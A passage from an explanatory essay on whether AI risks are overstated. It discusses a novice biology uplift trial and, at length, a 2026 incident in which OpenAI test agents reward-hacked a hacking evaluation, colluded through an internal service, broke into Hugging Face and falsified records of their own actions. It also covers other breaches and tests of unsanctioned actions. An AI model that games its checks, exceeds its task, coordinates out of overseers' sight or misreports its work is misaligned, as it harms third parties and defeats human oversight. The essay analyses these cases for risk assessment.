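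The evidence here still casts doubt on Premise 1. Attackers have used present AI to break into government bodies and companies and steal the personal data of tens of thousands of people, and they did much of it with models well behind the frontier. Sceptics are right that none of the confirmed cases killed anyone or shut down essential services, and that skilled people might have done the same things more slowly without AI, but this doesn't show that AI is too weak to do serious harm.

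### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The evidence from biology supports the sceptics much more. A model can score well on written questions about viruses, but making a virus also requires keeping cells alive, handling tiny volumes of liquid and noticing when something looks wrong. To test whether AI helps with this practical work, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues put 153 people with little or no laboratory experience in a Massachusetts laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

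The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups, both with internet access. One group had AI tools blocked, while the other could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The comparison therefore measures uplift, meaning what AI adds to everything else a curious amateur would use.

Both groups attempted the same five tasks, which together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used was harmless. The researchers gave participants safety training but no instructions for the tasks, so participants had to work out which materials they needed. They could try each task as often as they liked. The main question, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many people would complete the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

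Hardly anyone did. In the group with AI 5.2 per cent succeeded, and in the group without it 6.6 per cent. The table turns these percentages, and the predictions from before the trial, into approximate numbers of people:

| People completing the core tasks | Internet only (76) | Internet and AI (77) |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assumed when planning | 14 | 31 |
| What biologists and skilled forecasters predicted | 9 | 21 |
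| What happened | 5 | 4 |

The predictions were wrong about both groups, especially the one with AI. Experts had expected AI to more than double the success rate. Over the eight weeks, the people who used the models became less convinced that the models were helpful, while those without them became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. For the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

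### What nine successes can show

The headline result rests on nine people. If one more person with AI had finished, the two groups would have been level, and if two more had, the AI group would have been ahead. The result therefore can't show that AI made people worse at the work. It is statistically compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter of what it was without AI to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

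A trial with so few successes can easily miss a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73 per cent. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a huge effect but poor evidence against a moderate one.

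The rest of the data suggests that AI helped a little. On growing cells, 53 of the 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with 42 of the 76 without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The group with AI did better on 21 of these, although that often wasn't enough to finish the task.

The researchers built a statistical model that pooled the results across tasks and allowed for differences between people. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the one they had registered beforehand.

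Even a factor of 2.6 needs careful interpretation when the event is rare and terrible. If an amateur's chance of making a dangerous virus were 1 in 10,000, multiplying it by 2.6 would raise it to about 1 in 3,800. A sceptic can say that the chance is still tiny. A worried biologist can answer that one success might kill a great many people, whereas a single successful hack rarely does. They disagree about how many people would try and how much harm one of them could do, and the trial provides no evidence on either question.

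The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and were given materials that a terrorist would have to buy without attracting attention. The researchers had simplified some of the tasks, and nobody had to combine them into one project. But participants worked only four hours a day, could not study at home and had to stop after eight weeks, while a determined person could continue for years.

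The study's biggest limitation is that all the models it tested date from the middle of 2025. Later systems may avoid some of their mistakes, such as the wrong DNA sequences. Hong and colleagues mention a specialised biology system that makes far fewer errors in analysing sequences, and they warn against treating their result as a worst case. The result shows that the best chatbots in the summer of 2025 did not turn beginners into virologists, but making the same claim about the models of December 2026 would require newer evidence.

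The participants were novices, but some biosecurity experts worry about people with more training. Mediafax reports that Steph Guerra, a biologist at the RAND Corporation, is concerned about AI tools that help researchers plan experiments, because misuse of them could reduce the time and expertise that dangerous work requires. Someone with laboratory training can spot a wrong answer, ask a better question and carry out a good suggestion, all of which the novices found hard. They would start with a much better chance of success than 6.6 per cent, and could gain more from AI than a beginner who still has to learn how to keep cells alive.

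## When AI agents act beyond their instructions

The hackers who used Claude Code and ARTEX chose their own targets, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 attacked a target that nobody had given them. This attack bears on premise 1 because breaking into a company takes skill, and on premise 2 because no person intended the harm.

Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In the second, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, describe what they found during six days at OpenAI's offices.

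### How the agents came to attack Hugging Face

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent was given a program with a particular flaw and had to exploit that flaw to obtain a secret code, known as a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone, in a sandbox with no direct internet access.

To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that protect its products. The agents ran without the filters that block dangerous hacking and without the standing instructions that encourage a model to stay within bounds. No second model reviewed their riskier actions, though one can in OpenAI's products. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

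Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. From 7 July the company launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days, and agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat. On 8 July some of them discovered that they could leave notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software to all the agents. The main message board started with a stuck agent's request for ideas. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

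Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They didn't just submit the flags, because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained them. They spent days on ways to fool this grader. OpenAI didn't use one, and as Wijk and colleagues point out, the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

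Hugging Face hosts user-uploaded datasets, and the agents were trying to find clues there about how the scoring worked. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others had stopped what they were doing to join in. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrative access across several groups of machines. About 700 of the 1,200 agents took part.

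The two reports differ on what the agents were after. OpenAI describes an attempt to cheat by finding the solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the main aim was to learn how the scorer worked, although many agents also looked for solutions. They had AI systems read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and these were among them:

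| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

These numbers are rough, because the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail. They also used systems running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to do the reading. Wijk and colleagues caught several of its errors and say they cannot rule out that it misled them. The numbers of agents and messages are more reliable, since they come from the logs. OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it set the dates they could examine, agreed on the questions with them in advance and could remove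 confidential details.

### What the attack cost and how it ended

By OpenAI's count, the agents ran commands on 41 of the server units that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's code. They took a large private file from a user's account. They altered one private code collection and proposed a change to it, but the change never went into a release. They also broke into another organisation's application on a cloud service and used it as a base. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

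This was a deep intrusion into a well-known company, but nobody was injured, and the known losses are stolen data, exposed passwords and the cost of cleaning up. It was therefore near the lower end of serious harm. The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* notes that Hugging Face is worth $4.5 billion and has its own security team, and that a victim with fewer resources might have fared much worse.

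The agents acted on other machines by sending commands over the internet, while the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, stayed on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could therefore shut the agents down once it knew what they were doing.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended them, probably before they could submit their work. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later, when it did not yet know who was behind it.

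OpenAI discovered its part in the attack only because agents were also attacking its own network. That activity set off an alert on 19 July. The next day staff found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored elsewhere. When they contacted Hugging Face, which had ended the attack a week earlier, the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI then stopped the tests and made the connection public on 21 July.

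### The case for blaming the engineering

In an interview with Fortune in October 2026, LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called them "totally preventable" and said that many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity. In his view, the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked, and the problem was the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes.

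Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, also blames the company but is far less relaxed about it. The AI Now Institute quotes her as saying that OpenAI sidelined "very basic engineering practices" that would have prevented the incident. She argues that talk of rogue machines suits OpenAI because it shifts responsibility to the software and makes that software look extremely powerful.

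The events before the attack strongly support this reading. In May, agents in training were already leaving notes for one another in the same internal service, and some used it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed one case of each behavior around the end of that month. On 26 June, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service. An alert went off the next day, and staff traced the activity to the test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents used the service so heavily that it broke down. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The first message board of the new run appeared the next day.

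OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led it to act sooner, and that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who worked on the ExploitGym test, said it comes with a sandbox that restricts which outside services an agent can reach, though companies may substitute their own, according to an article reposted on SoylentNews.

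The argument about language has legal consequences. By November a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of several states had opened inquiries. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour and neglect management's decisions risk building OpenAI's defence for it. The warning is fair, because the fact that an agent did something nobody asked for should not excuse the people who gave it the opportunity.

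LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what OpenAI asked is less convincing. The instructions told them to use one specific flaw in one program, and said that any other approach would fail. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that thought attacking Hugging Face was part of its task, and many wrote that it was not. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This evidence also weakens Gyges' reading that agents told to hack had made a reasonable mistake about the target. LeCun is right in the looser sense that OpenAI had asked for passing scores and the agents were mostly trying to get them.

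### The case for blaming the models' behaviour

Helen Toner runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board. Her article *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026) argues that the incident followed from a well-known tendency called reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to meet its goal. She writes that developers had expected something like this for years, and that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent it. She adds that current policy would not have required OpenAI to tell anyone, because the rules focus on models that a company is about to release and largely ignore those it uses internally.

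OpenAI's own findings show how training can produce the tendency. During training, a model attempts an enormous number of tasks, an automatic grader scores the results, and the training process makes whatever led to a high score more likely, including shortcuts. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social network so that it showed a particular time, but the site had no way of setting the time. The agent discovered that its browser had far-reaching privileges on the machine, used them to give itself full control, changed the time, and received a reward.

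OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that this kind of probing had become more common over time. Agents had also learned to share information through channels nobody had set up for them, and the more serious cases of this rose sharply. The behaviour therefore began before anyone put the model into ExploitGym. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

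That conclusion could be self-serving, as Khlaaf suspects. But it doesn't clear OpenAI, because OpenAI also chose the training tasks and gave out the rewards. Accidentally training a model to cheat is an engineering mistake too, though one much harder to find than a security flaw in a sandbox.

The agents' behaviour was also stranger than the single-minded pursuit of a score. Some gave up their own chance of success to help the others. One still had a very large budget left and was reluctant to end its run, but other agents persuaded it to do so in order to learn how the scorer worked. Another agent, which was taking part in a large break-in, asked the board for permission to email a researcher from an account it had found. It dropped the idea after a second agent involved in the break-in objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access).

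OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and thinks the habit carried over to agents that were supposed to be working separately. If so, a trait that is useful in one setting can turn up in another where nobody has considered its effects.

### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Much of this dispute disappears if we distinguish between what the agents could do, what they tended to do and what the setup let them do. LeCun and Khlaaf talk mostly about the setup, while Toner talks mostly about the agents' tendencies. When she says that nobody knows how to prevent those tendencies, she may not mean that nobody could have prevented this break-in.

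The agents' capability is the least disputed point. They found software flaws that the makers didn't know about, and combined them with stolen logins to move through a technology company's systems. Working together helped a great deal. Wijk and colleagues think that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done some of this alone. The agents also misread patterns, got in each other's way and crashed their own machines, but with hundreds of them at work, the failures of a few didn't matter much.

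Propensity is harder to measure. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it. Some had ethical doubts, but these seldom changed what they did. One agent reasoned that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, but none of them did.

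We can infer little from the 90 per cent figure about an ordinary agent on an ordinary job. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the board, and most of those had impossible tasks. Models had failed to solve 22 per cent of the tasks in the test, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the board. Agents that could keep working longer were also more likely to end up there. By the time the attack began, an undecided agent saw a board full of others already taking part.

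Instructions also seem to matter a great deal. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. With the instructions and software used in its public products, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. If that result holds up, the tendency is much easier to control than Toner's article implies. But these were preliminary experiments by the company that sells the products, on behaviour it had just learned to look for. They also don't show how well the instructions would work against a different kind of shortcut.

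The test's setup also made the attack possible. Safeguards were switched off, a shared service let agents meet and reach the outside world, and nobody stopped the test when it first went wrong. The attack might never have happened if any of these conditions had been missing, or if the agents had been less capable. Whether a sandbox holds depends on what is inside it, and the one that let these agents out might have held the models of two years earlier indefinitely. LeCun's explanation therefore does not support premise 1, because a system too weak to do harm would not need a well-built sandbox.

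### Preventable accidents and normal accidents

LeCun concludes from the bad engineering that there is little to worry about. Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* points out that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also blamed OpenAI's management, but concluded that companies must answer for what their agents do. Because both men start from the same diagnosis, it can't settle which conclusion is right.

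A preventable accident can still be serious, because its seriousness depends on its effects. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, compared the incident to a chemical company announcing that its product had eaten through the container and spilled into the neighbourhood. He told The National (2026) that people would demand transparency and stronger safeguards rather than admire the chemical. The neighbours would be angry, not reassured, to learn that the company should have bought a better container.

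Preventability does affect how many more incidents to expect. If an easy precaution would stop them all and every company takes it, there will be few more. Khlaaf's argument is most reassuring in that case. But she herself calls sandboxes "notoriously insecure", according to a TIME article excerpted in *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace*. The article also quotes an anonymous OpenAI employee who said that models had broken out before and that staff always tried to patch the holes, but that "it’s impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do".

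In 1984, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies are so complex that small faults will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw, however good the management. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because they come with the system. In his theory, the danger is greatest when one fault also leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. Perrow thought some normal accidents were bad enough to justify redesigning a technology or giving it up.

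The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies the idea to the Hugging Face attack and draws a more optimistic lesson. It compares the attack with the Morris worm of 1988, a program that a graduate student released to measure the size of the early internet. A mistake in the code made the worm spread out of control, and it disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The incident led to the first national team for responding to computer emergencies. The paper argues that an accident is valuable when it does limited damage and people can study its causes, and that society should improve its ability to respond before it bans whole categories of experiment.

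The attack fits Perrow's theory only in part. OpenAI describes "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, none of which would have been very alarming alone. That is close to what Perrow had in mind. But people had time to break the chain of events. Agents had been leaving notes for two months, and an alert had gone off two weeks before the break-in. Khlaaf's description of people neglecting the basics fits this accident better.

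Perrow's idea is more useful for understanding future accidents. Companies now run huge numbers of agents, connect them to many other systems and constantly change both. Better engineering would reduce accidents but is unlikely to eliminate them. The comparison with the Morris worm also has a limit. People could learn from the worm because they could examine its code and identify its author, whereas Hugging Face learned who had attacked it only when OpenAI came forward.

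### Other incidents and tests

If bad sandboxes at one company fully explained this behavior, agents at other companies should stay within bounds, and so should agents in tests where there is nothing to leak. The evidence from a few other cases is mixed.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations. According to the Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and the break-ins happened during hacking evaluations dating back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic attributed the break-ins to misconfigured evaluations.

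This shows that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI, but it otherwise supports LeCun's position. A model ordered to attack can break into a real company without any unusual tendency to do damage if the people who set up the exercise mistakenly leave that company within reach. The fewer barriers a model has to get around to reach a forbidden target, the less we learn about its tendency to do damage. The break-ins are still evidence of capability, because the victims' computers were real.

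In a more direct test of this tendency, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 test runs in July 2026. All 19 came from 10 of the runs, or about 8 per cent. With so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be from about 4 to 14 per cent. An unsanctioned action can be anything from a trivial overstep to an attack, so we can't tell from the rate alone how much harm to expect.

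In September, AISI published results from its tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, run in a simulated environment with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) against targets outside its task, without being asked to. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

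The targets were part of the simulation, so a leaky sandbox can't explain these attacks. That makes the result the best evidence here for Toner's reading. But it doesn't show that Astra is nearly five times as inclined as Sol to break the rules. Only completed attacks counted, and Sol may have started some that it wasn't skilled enough to finish. A model that can tell it is in a simulation may also take risks it would avoid elsewhere. And because the filters were off, the figure doesn't show how often Astra does this for paying customers.

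Ignoring this tendency would still be rash. If ordinary safeguards cut Astra's rate a hundredfold, the improvement OpenAI saw in its own test, the rate would fall from 29.2 per cent to about 0.3 per cent, and a company that ran 1,000 similar jobs could expect about three such attacks. The real number might be far lower, because few customers give an agent a hacking task. But behaviour that almost never occurs in a single conversation can occur regularly when companies run thousands of agents, and in July it took only one agent to find the logins that hundreds of others then used.

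### What the attack says about losing control

All of this is much weaker evidence about an AI takeover than about lesser harm. When Hugging Face cut the agents off, those still running mostly noted that their logins had stopped working, and some decided to wait until the service recovered. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about how to get past automatic security checks but showed only rare, weak signs of trying to hide from people. As far as anyone can tell, the agents had no plan beyond their own test scores and those of their fellow agents.

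At least 96 of the agents falsified part of the record of their own actions, in small trials of a method meant to deceive the imaginary grader. People would use the same records to find out what an agent had done. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse if it had helped them.

Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, called it a major warning shot in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and said it might be the last one we get. The first claim is easier to accept than the second. The agents showed that they could cooperate on a large scale, against their developer's wishes, for days before anyone at OpenAI connected them to the attack. But they did so for a test score, never took their weights elsewhere, and ran on machines that OpenAI could turn off.

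## Whether the greater dangers are speculative or distant

Premise 4 is about a catastrophe, and nothing that happened at Hugging Face came close to one. Sceptics often call an AI catastrophe speculative. They may mean that nobody has seen one, that nobody can explain how one would happen, or that nobody can say how likely one is.

A danger can be speculative in one of these ways and not in another. In early 1945 nobody had seen a nuclear explosion, but physicists could explain how one would work. People saw the plague for centuries before anyone knew what caused it. The two catastrophes that worry safety researchers most also differ:

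| Meaning of "speculative" | Mass-casualty misuse | Lasting loss of human control |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has seen it | True of the whole, but criminals and spies already use AI in real attacks | True of the whole, but agents have acted against their instructions for days |
| Nobody knows how it would happen | Mostly false | Partly true, especially of the last steps |
| Nobody can give it a reliable probability | True, though researchers can measure some steps | True |

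### Mass-casualty misuse

No attacker is known to have killed large numbers of people with the help of a chatbot or an AI agent. The nearest evidence comes from computer break-ins in which AI did much of the work, and from a laboratory trial in which it may have helped novices a little. Nobody has yet seen AI enable someone to complete the hardest parts of making a biological weapon.

The way such an attack would work is understood. States have made biological weapons without AI, and natural viruses have killed millions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the main obstacles in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). An attacker has to obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and learn practical skills that are hard to pick up from text. The uncertainty is about how far AI lowers these obstacles and how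 many people would then attempt an attack.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the risk of bioweapons is real. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they said it was no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because the information was already online. That is a good argument against blaming a chatbot for repeating a textbook, but it is weaker when a system can find the mistake in someone's experiment, which a web page can't do.

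### Loss of control

People use "loss of control" for events of very different sizes. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, took 12 scenarios from the literature and compared how much harm each would do and how hard it would be to stop. They distinguish three degrees:

- **Deviation:** some harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily.
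- **Bounded loss of control:** great damage or suffering that people can contain only with difficulty, and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control:** permanent harm of the greatest severity, such as human extinction.

On this scale, the Hugging Face attack was a deviation, and there are no examples yet of the other two. The scale leaves out a gradual loss of human influence, which Stix and colleagues set aside as too uncertain. A future where people survived but never regained control would also be a catastrophe, but it would therefore be hard to place on the scale.

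Stuart Russell uses the term more broadly. "We are already seeing significant loss of control events happening," he said in November 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. He pointed out that the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. In September, a United Nations scientific panel had defined loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The July attack arguably met that definition, which sets no minimum duration, but only for a few days. Stix and colleagues warn that without a clear definition, people may raise false alarms over events that fall short of loss of control.

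Several behaviours that could together produce a lasting loss of control have now appeared separately. Agents have ignored the limits of their task, cooperated against their developer's wishes, gained administrator access to other people's machines and falsified records of their own actions. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed a further case in which an agent wrote, but never ran, scripts intended to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that training meant to help models resist prompt injection caused this behaviour, the Hindustan Times reports.

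No model is known to have kept itself running on computers its developer couldn't turn off, covered its own costs or defeated a determined attempt to shut it down. An essay in the Breakthrough Journal, whose authors have spent much of their careers criticising predictions of environmental doom, adds that the high-profile incidents all involved models in training or in tests of their limits. The authors see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

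The explanation of how humans would permanently lose control is also incomplete. In a famous thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system that interpreted its goal so literally would never gain the power to do this. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch some quickly, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it important work.

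This reply is less reassuring because, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI continued its tests after staff had seen agents misbehave. A deceptive system could also behave well in early trials and badly later. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem. They argue that developers have the advantage because developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to detect deception.

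The last steps by which AI might cause extinction are the least clear. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, tried to rule out particular routes. According to an essay in the Breakthrough Journal, RAND ruled out nuclear war because existing warheads could kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions, but not everyone. It thought AI might cause extinction by secretly making huge amounts of very potent greenhouse gases. The essay asks why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry couldn't also make more warheads. This is a fair objection to RAND's reasoning, but it makes the nuclear route harder to dismiss. The essay also argues that the distinction between extinction and a nuclear war with survivors shouldn't matter much, since such a war would still be unthinkable.

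### Does a risk without a number count as zero?

Some employees of AI companies put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 per cent or more. The newsletter Big Technology calls these estimates guesswork and the risk "completely unquantifiable". It objects that adding a percentage makes a guess look like mathematics. The Breakthrough Journal essay is also sceptical of such estimates, popularly called "p(doom)".

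Narayanan and Kapoor explain that forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither similar past events nor an exact model to work from, so they rely on personal judgment, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of many earlier accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules and the cards.

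These critics are right that the large estimates are poorly founded, but the small ones are no better. Ng's figure of 1 in 10 million is a million times smaller than 10 per cent. In a world of 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 800 at Ng's figure and 800 million at 10 per cent. No government could use a range that wide to decide how much to spend on prevention.

Being unable to calculate the risk doesn't make it zero, and an estimate of zero would itself be very confident. Someone who finds an unlabelled bottle in a garage can't calculate the chance that it contains poison, but that is no reason to drink from it. Big Technology scorns the percentages, but it also says it would be unwise to discount the fears completely.

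A sceptic can answer that the same argument would justify preparing for an alien invasion. Nobody can calculate the chance of that either, and no government has a department for it. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, writes that speculation is limited only by imagination, so policymakers should first work out which harms are most likely. He would start with the biased automated decisions that researchers have already documented.

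The other two meanings of "speculative" help here because, even without a probability for any of these risks, we can ask how many of the necessary steps people have seen and how many they can explain. They have seen and can explain many of the steps for mass-casualty misuse, fewer for lasting loss of control (though far more than in 2015), and none for an alien invasion. Salvaggio is right that likely harms deserve attention, but severity matters too, and people can work on biased decisions without ignoring pandemics.

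Narayanan and Kapoor use "speculative" in a narrower sense, for a risk whose true size may be zero and where further research could resolve the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled it. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative in this sense, but not nuclear war, because further observation is unlikely to tell us whether a war will happen.

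Astronomers responded to the asteroid by measuring it more carefully, so calling a danger speculative is hardly a reason to stop studying it. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because the asteroid's path was settled before anyone measured it, while the danger from AI depends partly on what companies build and what they let it do. Research can't measure decisions that nobody has made yet. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a long reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, rejects the idea that people can separate out speculative risks and give them lower priority.

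### Why AI may change the world slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best case that the graver dangers are distant, and their argument doesn't depend on AI staying weak. They expect capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans, for example, have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because of their knowledge and tools.

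On this account, AI becomes dangerous in two steps. A system first gains power as it becomes more capable, and then escapes human control. Many safety researchers doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to make sure that a powerful system's goals would match people's. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining power. Companies can give a system only the access it needs, audit it and install automatic cut-offs, much as they do with other dangerous machinery.

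They also expect organisations to hand over power slowly, because inventing a method, building a product and getting people to rely on it are separate stages with their own delays. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electric power, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan still expected the largest effects to take decades.

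The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything. It also notes that X put Grok back online soon after the "MechaHitler" posts, and people kept asking it for facts. It considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important users. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis, so their case for slow adoption doesn't cover it.

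Wide use of AI among doctors doesn't have to mean that AI has much power, since a doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan still makes the decision. The point about AI companies is harder to answer, because they can use a new model on the day they finish it and have strong reasons to let it work on the next one.

Slow adoption also offers little protection against misuse, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in May 2026. Someone who wants to attack a hospital can use a new AI system at once, even though the hospital may need years to adopt it. To counter misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience, which means helping society withstand harm and recover from it. They recommend checking orders for synthetic DNA, paying people to find security flaws, and using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids.

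They prefer resilience to restricting who can have powerful AI, because one leak or a cheaper training method could defeat the restrictions, and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. They concede in the same Knight First Amendment Institute essay that governments have done little of this work so far. Resilience suits some dangers better than others, since a hospital can restore its files after an attack but nobody can plan to recover from a permanent loss of control. Still, a well-defended network would obstruct a rogue agent as well as a criminal.

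### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds about

The incidents of 2026 led Kapoor and Narayanan to revise their views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test a model, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underestimated how unevenly AI improves, and so how quickly it could get better at hacking.

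Slow adoption by customers can't delay harm from a model that has no customers, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack in July. Kapoor and Narayanan now want urgent action on AI hacking and more investment in controlling agents. They think known methods would have prevented that attack but won't be enough for more capable systems.

They also say that much of their view has held up. They had predicted that dangerous behaviour would appear gradually, and the agents of 2026 drew attention while still bad at hiding and, in the authors' judgment, far from able to do serious harm. They must not count a deep break-in at a large company as serious harm, but their general point is fair. But gradual progress gives people time to react only if someone is watching, and OpenAI noticed the July attack only after it was over.

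Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. That prediction looks less safe now, because in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI increased donations to charity about three times as much as professional canvassers did. The experiments don't refute the prediction, since people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had already said of an earlier test.

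Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says his framework holds unless there is a break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously but does not worry much about it. The AI Futures Project thinks no sudden break is necessary, because growth can be smooth and still too fast for anyone to adapt.

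### What forecasters expect

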